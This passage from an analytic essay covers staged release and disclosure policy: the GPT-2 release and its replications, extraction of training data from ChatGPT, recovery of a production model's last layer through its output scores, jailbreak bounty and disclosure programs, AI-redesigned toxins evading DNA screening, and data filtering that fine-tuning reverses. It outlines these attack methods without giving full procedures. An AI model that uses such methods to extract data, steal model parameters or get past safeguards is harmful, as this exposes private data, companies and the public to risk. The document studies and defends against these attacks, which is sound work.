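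An opponent could also make detection harder by training the model further. One of the simpler methods scored 83% to 85% on ordinary GPT-2 text, but only 76% after the researchers had trained the model further on Amazon reviews. Detectors trained on the smaller models' text did worse on the larger models' text. This is a problem for staged release, because defenders who have only the small model will build detectors that work less well on the larger ones. The sample texts that OpenAI published in May largely solved this problem. Publishing them was probably the most useful idea in the whole process, because it gave anyone building a detector examples from the largest model without releasing the model itself.

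The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four extremist movements, and it produced propaganda that was mostly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector, GROVER, missed most of this text. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so an analyst who saw it flag even 1% or 2% of an account's posts would have grounds for suspicion.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. The three larger models each wrote 300 stories from the opening sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the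 largest. One reader complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the writer was not human.

The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said the small increase made it more inclined to release the last one. This is a weak argument. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. They had also tested the models one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed. A propagandist can throw away the bad stories, so the best ones matter more than the average. The largest model's story got a perfect score from 19 readers, compared with 14 for the next size down. OpenAI was also comparing the last model with one it had published three months earlier, which is the "boiling frog" problem that Williams and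 colleagues describe, within a single company.

### Copies made by students

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them published nothing, but two student projects became widely known.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did most of his work on a replica of GPT-2 in April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800, and had also used a large amount of free computing from Google. He announced that he would publish his model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI and others, he kept it private because he had come to think that researchers should be able to delay a release over safety concerns without being penalized for it.

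The copy also performed poorly. In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 44 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 19 for GPT-2. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had published in February. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed differences in his training setup. Withholding the training code therefore seems to have hindered him, although he believed the faults were easy to fix.

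Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modeling, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted GROVER's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested it on, and they put it online for anyone to download. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best tool for recognizing machine-written text.

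The public therefore had a comparable model after about six months instead of nine, and a group with money and some skill could have had one sooner. By November other developers had published larger models, so the final weeks of delay served only as practice for later staged releases. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give other researchers a complete example of a staged release.

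Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, writes in *Import AI 375* (2024) that there would probably have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Nobody can test this, but the subtitle of the Brown students' article, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", is consistent with it.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

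Academic researchers in the field mostly disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that they complained the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. Packt Hub collected some of the reactions on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' attempts to reproduce its results. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the affair a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying it had done good work, made the work look more important by keeping it secret, and got to talk about saving the world.

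The suspicion was understandable. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration, while most scientists had to take its claims on trust. Clark now concedes that the company ran too few experiments to support its warnings. It tested fake news articles, for example, but not impersonation. The critics' complaints are in tension, since researchers lose less by being denied an unremarkable model. But even a mediocre model can be worth studying, especially for its biases, and outsiders needed the full version to check whether OpenAI's fears were reasonable.

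OpenAI's defenders had a better argument than the danger of GPT-2 itself: laboratories would one day build something dangerous, and they could practice on a weak model with little at stake. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering misuse before each release was the only sustainable way to make progress. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might be useful as a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which quotes Huyen, notes that staged release did not catch on. Most companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them.

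A laboratory that warns the public about a weak model, even as practice, may find it harder to be believed when it warns about a strong one.

### Why the missing wave of misuse proves little

In March 2025 OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release before leaving the company, objected that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, much as it claimed to do in 2025. He feared a standard that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify a delay. The following month Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 partly because of those dangers.

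Reports of little misuse up to November 2019 concern only the smaller models, because OpenAI had not yet published the largest. They support a forecast about the largest model only if the danger grows smoothly with size, so the absence of a wave of misuse does not by itself show that the delay was pointless.

If the delay itself had prevented harm, misuse would probably have risen once anyone could download the full model, unless defenders had prepared well during the nine months. There is no sign of such a rise, and the main technical defense was a detector that OpenAI considered inadequate on its own. The announcement may have made people warier of what they read online, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

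GPT-2's weakness is a more convincing explanation. Clark writes that every misuse on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He adds that misuse became common only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. Using GPT-2 took some programming skill and patient editing, and a spammer capable of both could probably manage without it. This is one insider's judgment in hindsight, but it fits the timing.

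Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. The monitors read public forums, where a competent intelligence service would not discuss its plans. OpenAI's detector reached 90% accuracy only for passages of about 70 words or more, and many social media posts and product reviews are shorter than that. Large numbers of obvious fakes would have been hard to miss, so any hidden misuse was probably modest or carefully targeted.

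Even if GPT-2 was harmless, the decision to stage its release may have been reasonable in February 2019, when OpenAI did not know this and could still publish the full model later. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against remembering only that OpenAI looked silly, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. If the mistake was to give a warning without enough tests, the remedy is better testing, and a later warning backed by good tests should be considered.

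### GPT-2 and the models of 2026

The fears about GPT-2 rested on guesses about how readers and propagandists would behave. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which developers can test much more directly. The false alarm over GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence that the alarm over Mythos Preview was also false.

Releasing small models first may work less well when the danger is that a model can write working exploits. Readers found GPT-2's stories gradually more believable as the models got larger, so each model gave a fair idea of what to expect from the next. But if a small model cannot write a working exploit, that is little evidence about whether a larger one can.

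Models like GPT-2 have become easier to copy since 2019, but frontier models have become harder. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 five years later, so no laboratory could have kept that level of ability to itself for long. Two students could not train a frontier model of 2026 on borrowed computers, but a rival company can, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that one matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills within weeks. Leaks can spread a model even faster. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

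A laboratory deciding how long to delay a model's release needs to know how close its competitors are to building a similar one. Solaiman and colleagues tried to find this out in 2019 and mostly failed, because other groups kept their unpublished work private. They recommended that laboratories set up ways to tell one another about such work before publishing it. Competing companies have commercial reasons not to do this. But a company that doesn't know what its rivals have can easily keep withholding a model after the delay has stopped protecting anyone.

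## Flaws in AI models reported under a deadline

Outsiders who find flaws in a released model have to decide whom to tell. In 2023 and 2024, two overlapping teams, with many members from Google DeepMind, tried coordinated disclosure with a deadline of about 90 days for flaws in commercial language models.

### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorize some of their training text, which may include private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce passages of its training data word for word. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as much. They checked that the passages were genuine by searching nine terabytes of web text for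 matches of at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words). Standard tests had missed the problem because ChatGPT's training as a polite assistant hid it, making ChatGPT look about 50 times more private than any earlier model.

According to the team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behavior on July 11, 2023, and the team realized what it meant on July 31. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models in which they had found memorized text.

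In early August, before OpenAI heard of the flaw, several other people noticed the same behavior and at least one described it on Twitter, but none of them realized that the output was training data. Others took about a month to rediscover the trick. By staying silent after that, the team mostly withheld the explanation, which any reader of those posts could have worked out.

SecurityWeek reported that the attack stopped working after OpenAI was told about it. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test in which a version of the same model, accessed through Microsoft's cloud service, still produced similar output. The reporter could not confirm that the text came from the training data. If it did, the flaw had to be fixed separately in each company's service.

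Even a complete repair of this kind blocks only one method of attack. Nasr and his co-authors compare it to a filter that stops one wording of an attack on a database but leaves the database vulnerable to others. ChatGPT still contained the memorized text, and other requests might extract it. Removing the text would probably require retraining the model.

Nasr and colleagues published partly to warn developers against using such models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. Judging disclosure only by how quickly a flaw is patched misses this benefit. Even when nobody can repair a flaw, people who know about it can keep their private data out of the affected models.

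### The size of a secret model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of a model. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by W, a table with l rows and h columns, to produce a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. Since h is much smaller than l, all possible sets of scores lie in a space of h dimensions. Anyone who collects enough complete sets can work out h, the model's width, by counting how many are linearly independent. They can also recover W from the same data, up to a mathematical transformation.

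The team spent less than $20 to recover the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048). They also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results, and the team then deleted the data.

A blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains that the team had known of the method since 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. In December they notified every company they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant worked on their models. Google changed its interface after 90 days, and OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024, shortly before the paper appeared. Both companies restricted the combined use of two optional features, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered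 one of the features, so it had nothing to fix.

The weakness comes from the model's design. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered it independently and concluded, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, that a company could stop the leak by removing a feature that customers use for legitimate purposes or by training a new model with a different design.

At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5-turbo models. The same month, Finlayson's team published an estimate of about 4,096 for one version. Their measurements pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on the lower number because designers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the measurement up. Their estimate was partly a guess, so withholding the exact figure still kept some information from the public.

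The request seems to have protected a trade secret more than anyone's safety. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not let a competitor rebuild the layer, and Carlini's team saw no immediate practical consequences even from recovering the layer itself. Finlayson's team considered the leak useful because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. Making the attack more expensive also makes this check more expensive.

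### Where the procedure fits badly

Both cases ended with changes before publication, but neither shows that the deadline caused them. In one respect, reporting under a deadline suits AI models better than ordinary software, because when a company repairs a model on its own servers, every user of that service gets the repair at once. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent, which could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

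Those flaws lay partly in conventional software, whereas a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, exploits behavior the model learned in training. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims could be true, since blocking one known class is much easier than making a model resist classes nobody has discovered yet.

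It can also be unclear when a repair is finished. A patched web server either runs an attacker's command or refuses it, but a jailbreak may still work one time in five, or reveal only information that is easy to find elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. It would score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. If a repair means an attack takes ten times as much effort, someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and at present the company that sells the model usually decides.

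Researchers have published methods that each get past the safeguards of several companies' models. Someone who finds such a method has to contact each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If the finder waits for all of them, the public won't hear about the flaw until the slowest company is ready.

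The maker of an open-weight model can repair the next version, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, advises organizations that accept reports to take account of altered copies that nobody controls. A deadline can't get all of these copies repaired. The people who run them could add their own filters if they knew about the flaw, but the maker often doesn't know who they are, so telling them will usually mean telling attackers as well.

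### Finding someone who will take the report

Many companies have no procedure at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws explicitly. Companies that make models did better, with 8% lacking a channel. Acceptance depended heavily on the type of flaw:

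| Type of flaw | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Extracting a model's parameters | 90% |
| Hidden instructions in text that a model reads | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| False statements by the model | 17% |

The policies therefore tend to accept flaws that resemble conventional security problems, including theft from the company, and to exclude flaws that mainly endanger other people.

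OpenAI's rules make a similar distinction. Software companies record known flaws in a public catalog called CVE, which gives each flaw a number. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other flaws in model behavior from its policy for assigning these numbers, and directs people to separate channels to report them. It also generally assigns no number to flaws on its own servers. This makes some sense because customers have no patch to install, but without a catalog entry, outsiders may never learn that the flaw existed or how long the repair took.

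The separate channels often require participants to stay silent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request, but applicants need the company's approval to join, and Anthropic alone grades the results. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose even repaired jailbreaks, and OpenAI's bounty for biological and chemical dangers has similar terms. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. These agreements can last indefinitely, unlike an embargo.

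People who stay outside such programs may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to the safety address of Elon Musk's company xAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and both he and Gleave, who runs an organization that tests models for developers, have a professional interest in better channels. However, the companies themselves wrote the terms that both criticize.

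Anthropic has since shown that it can do without these restrictions. In 2026, the US government forced it to withdraw its model Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an unpaid program for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone may take part without signing a secrecy agreement. Participants may tell other affected companies, and they may publish after agreeing on a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for jailbreaks that pose chemical and biological dangers. Descriptions of those jailbreaks could stay dangerous for longer, so Anthropic has a reason to restrict the details. But this hardly justifies forbidding researchers to say that they found a jailbreak and when the company fixed it.

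### Legal protection and a common form

Testing a model's safeguards usually violates the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers therefore delayed their work, chose less sensitive subjects or shared results only with friends. The paper proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts for such testing (a technical safe harbor).

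Researchers are hard to tell from attackers who pose as them, and a company that makes this judgment alone can favor its friends. The proposal would let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or require companies to offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching would keep out some impostors, but it might exclude capable people without institutional backing.

Companies have adopted part of this proposal. Piao and colleagues found legal protection for testers in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The proposal may not explain the difference, because the policies that mentioned AI were more detailed in nearly every respect. The protection may also be missing where testers need it most, since many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programs that provide it.

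*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, calls for a standard form for reporting flaws and a center to distribute the reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a center could let companies and agencies subscribe to labels on the reports. Meta, for example, would receive every report about its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency would receive every report about cybersecurity.

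FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, puts much of this into practice. Its developers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The new form has six required questions and up to 30 fields in all. FLARE-AI suggests recipients and, if the reporter agrees, sends one report to several companies, databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC. It doesn't store reports centrally by default, so a thief could not steal a whole collection of reports on unrepaired flaws.

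Several organizations have promised to connect their systems to it, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Easier reporting also does little if companies ignore the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected companies under a limited embargo and publish statistics on repair times. That would restore the pressure of a deadline, as long as companies accepted the clearinghouse's grades.

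### Sharing among laboratories

Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already exchange such information privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to share flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal models, and signs that a model has dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for safety and security. It defends confidentiality by arguing that companies will share less if they fear fines, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors.

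Sharing flaws privately makes sense when they affect several companies, because each can start repairs without alerting attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. But it gave no figures for how many flaws members shared or how long they took to repair them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement is working well or hardly used.

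Outside researchers may also spend months rediscovering a flaw that six companies already know about, and customers cannot see which company is slow to act. Software users were in a similar position before Bugtraq. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Attackers would learn less from report counts and repair times than they already learn from Project Zero's early announcements.

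## AI-designed toxins and the screening of DNA orders

Biologists argued about withholding research before AI companies did. In late 2011 the journals *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish papers by two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team had made a virus, based wholly or partly on H5N1 bird flu, that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

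In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. In March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature. The board also argued that international cooperation against pandemics depends on sharing information freely.

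Redaction would also have kept details from some scientists and health officials who had good reasons to see them. A World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details with only those people. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

The board faced a harder choice than someone who finds a flaw in a web server. The nearest thing to a patch for a flu virus is a vaccine, which takes months to manufacture and then has to reach billions of people. AI created a similar problem for biologists in 2023, but they could at least repair the software that checks orders for DNA.

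### How companies check an order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and ships it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that companies normally compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and set aside close matches for review. They also check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

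The comparison depends on a dangerous sequence resembling one in the database, which AI design tools make less certain. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what it does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a design tool can propose a chain that has little in common with a known toxin but might still act like it. The Microsoft researchers who studied this problem compared this kind of redesign to paraphrasing a sentence.

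### Ten months of silence

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began the work while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), they used AI to redesign the poison ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies to see whether the companies' screening would catch them. Nearly all the redesigns passed. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested it on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, held up the paper and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

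In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that the team copied the way software researchers handle a zero-day. The team alerted DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers and worked with them in confidence for ten months. Horvitz and Wittmann played the attacker, giving each company new redesigns to classify, while the companies changed their software to look for features the redesigns tended to keep.

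The researchers called this work the Paraphrase Project. Their project page dates their first internal report to October 27, 2023. They released a preprint about 14 months later, in December 2024, and published the full paper in *Science* in October 2025.

The full study was much larger than the first test: the team generated about 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Before the patches, the screening programs recognized nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigns. The programs differed, and Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report only that some could not detect the redesigns reliably, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. After the patches, the programs flagged an average of 97% of the redesigns that seemed more likely to work like the original protein.

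Screening still missed the other 3%. That is less alarming than it would be for a virus scanner, because a flagged order comes with a customer's name, and someone who kept trying would probably attract attention. But the 97% figure excludes designs that the researchers' software rated less likely to work, and some of those ratings may be wrong.

The secrecy was probably worthwhile. The companies were already cooperating, and several of their employees co-authored the paper, so the team didn't need to publish the flaw to hurry them. The patches also had to reach only a few screening programs, whereas a Windows patch has to reach millions of computers. The design tools were open source, so the main danger was that someone else would think of testing them against screening software and find the same weakness. By keeping quiet, the team avoided giving other people the idea.

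### Whether the designs would work

Nobody made any of the redesigned toxins. The researchers used software to predict which ones would fold correctly, so the first test showed that dangerous-looking designs could pass the screening, but not whether a working toxin could.

Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, took the risk seriously but pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a sequence into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, which he thought was an important limitation. Many of the designs may be impossible to make in useful quantities. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire said in the same piece that people should be aware of the problem but not alarmed.

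Testing the designs directly would have meant making toxins, so Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins instead (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). The results suggest design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and looks different enough to evade the patched software. This is reassuring, though a harmless protein may be easier or harder to redesign than a toxin.

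The original team later tested whether a customer could also evade the screening by ordering a gene in pieces. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, took 5,505 of the designs considered more likely to work, cut them into fragments and ran the fragments through the four patched programs. Two programs detected even shorter fragments than the US government's 2024 screening framework required. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

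These results apply to the design tools available now. Wittmann and colleagues warn that the current kind of screening will fail if AI can design working proteins that hardly resemble anything in the databases. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. But Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use. The 2024 patch is therefore a temporary fix that still needs a replacement.

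### Companies that do not screen

The patch protects the public only if DNA companies use it. A company that doesn't screen its orders saves money but endangers everyone else, whereas a business that ignores a software update mostly endangers itself, except when the flaw lets something like a worm spread to other computers.

Even companies that screen orders may handle the same order differently. In June 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, ordered DNA for tests that detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The first company noticed the smallpox sequence and checked the customer before going ahead. NIST then sent the same order to other companies and found that their procedures varied.

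Governments could require screening, but *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that some hesitate to put their own companies at a disadvantage. The system's developers hope that free, automated screening will make regulation easier. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward a mix of guidance and legislation. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

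Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house, so there may be no order for a DNA company to check. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of Wittmann's co-authors, points to a 2023 executive order that encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers. President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025.

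These gaps limit what secrecy about the redesigned toxins could achieve. Someone who buys from a company that doesn't screen has no need to disguise the order, so knowing how wouldn't help them. The secrecy mattered at companies that screened carefully, where a disguised order had a good chance of getting through until the patch arrived.

### Sharing the withheld data

*Science* rejected the team's first submission because it left out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. Government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts had given the researchers conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could check the study and build on it, while others wanted the team to withhold information.

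The published paper leaves out the sensitive data and code. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) keeps them. As Microsoft describes it, IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the software itself. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. IBBIS may declassify material once the risk has fallen, and may hand the collection to another organization if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program indefinitely.

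The flu board had no system like this in 2012. Horvitz believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally accept tiered access for dangerous information. The team used IBBIS again for the data behind its 2026 study of fragments.

Tiered access still relies partly on secrecy, though Horvitz presents it as an alternative, because users have to promise not to disclose what they receive. A scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted data may have trouble explaining it publicly. The committee also has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, which will be easier for a professor at a famous university than for a student at an obscure one. *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends that access rules be stricter for more dangerous tools and that developers balance security against fair access. A good test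 of whether IBBIS achieves that balance would be how it handles requests from small biosecurity groups in poorer countries.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of a model

Developers can also withhold information from the AI model by removing it from the training data. This appeals particularly to makers of open-weight models, because users can't unlock dangerous information that a model never learned.

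The best-known example in biology is Evo 2, an open-weight model that learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), its developers trained it on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life but left out viruses that can infect human, animal or plant cells. As intended, the model did poorly on human viruses.

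In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program searched every document for a list of terms connected with dangerous biology. The stricter version of the filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final phase and put the harmless ones back, so only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. Running both programs took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

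The researchers tested the models with questions on weapons-related biology, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that leaves the knowledge in the model but scrambles how the model processes it.

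Filtering a model's training data cannot help when the user supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text could simply read it, so the model may add little. But a model could still help a beginner understand a paper that would otherwise be too difficult. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but neither this nor any other defense the researchers tried held up when they combined the abstracts with fine-tuning.

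A company that runs a model on its own servers could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive documents in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher could then get help from the model that other users could not.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that ten thousand steps is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing, and they treat this as enough to reverse the filter. The filter is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who had the skill and the right text for fine-tuning.

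O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the harder part of fine-tuning a model on dangerous material. The collection they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and they think truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Their argument is reasonable for the practical knowledge needed to make a weapon, but much weaker for models trained on DNA or proteins, because public databases already hold most of the virus sequences that developers leave out of the training data.

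Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on viruses its developers had excluded from its original training data. In under an hour on a single high-end chip, the model learned to predict the sequences of a virus missing from both the original and new training data, provided the new data included close relatives. Fine-tuning worked less well for distant relatives. In one test, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning closed only part of the gap, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

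Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2 ranked mutations by their effect on viral proteins. A score of 0 means the ranking had no relation to laboratory results, and 1 means a perfect match. About 29 hours of fine-tuning raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without a filter. A simple statistical analysis of Evo 2's internal activity did almost as well without fine-tuning, so the filter had hidden some of this ability without removing it. Still, 0.164 is a low score, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the model's abilities were too limited for anyone to exploit easily.

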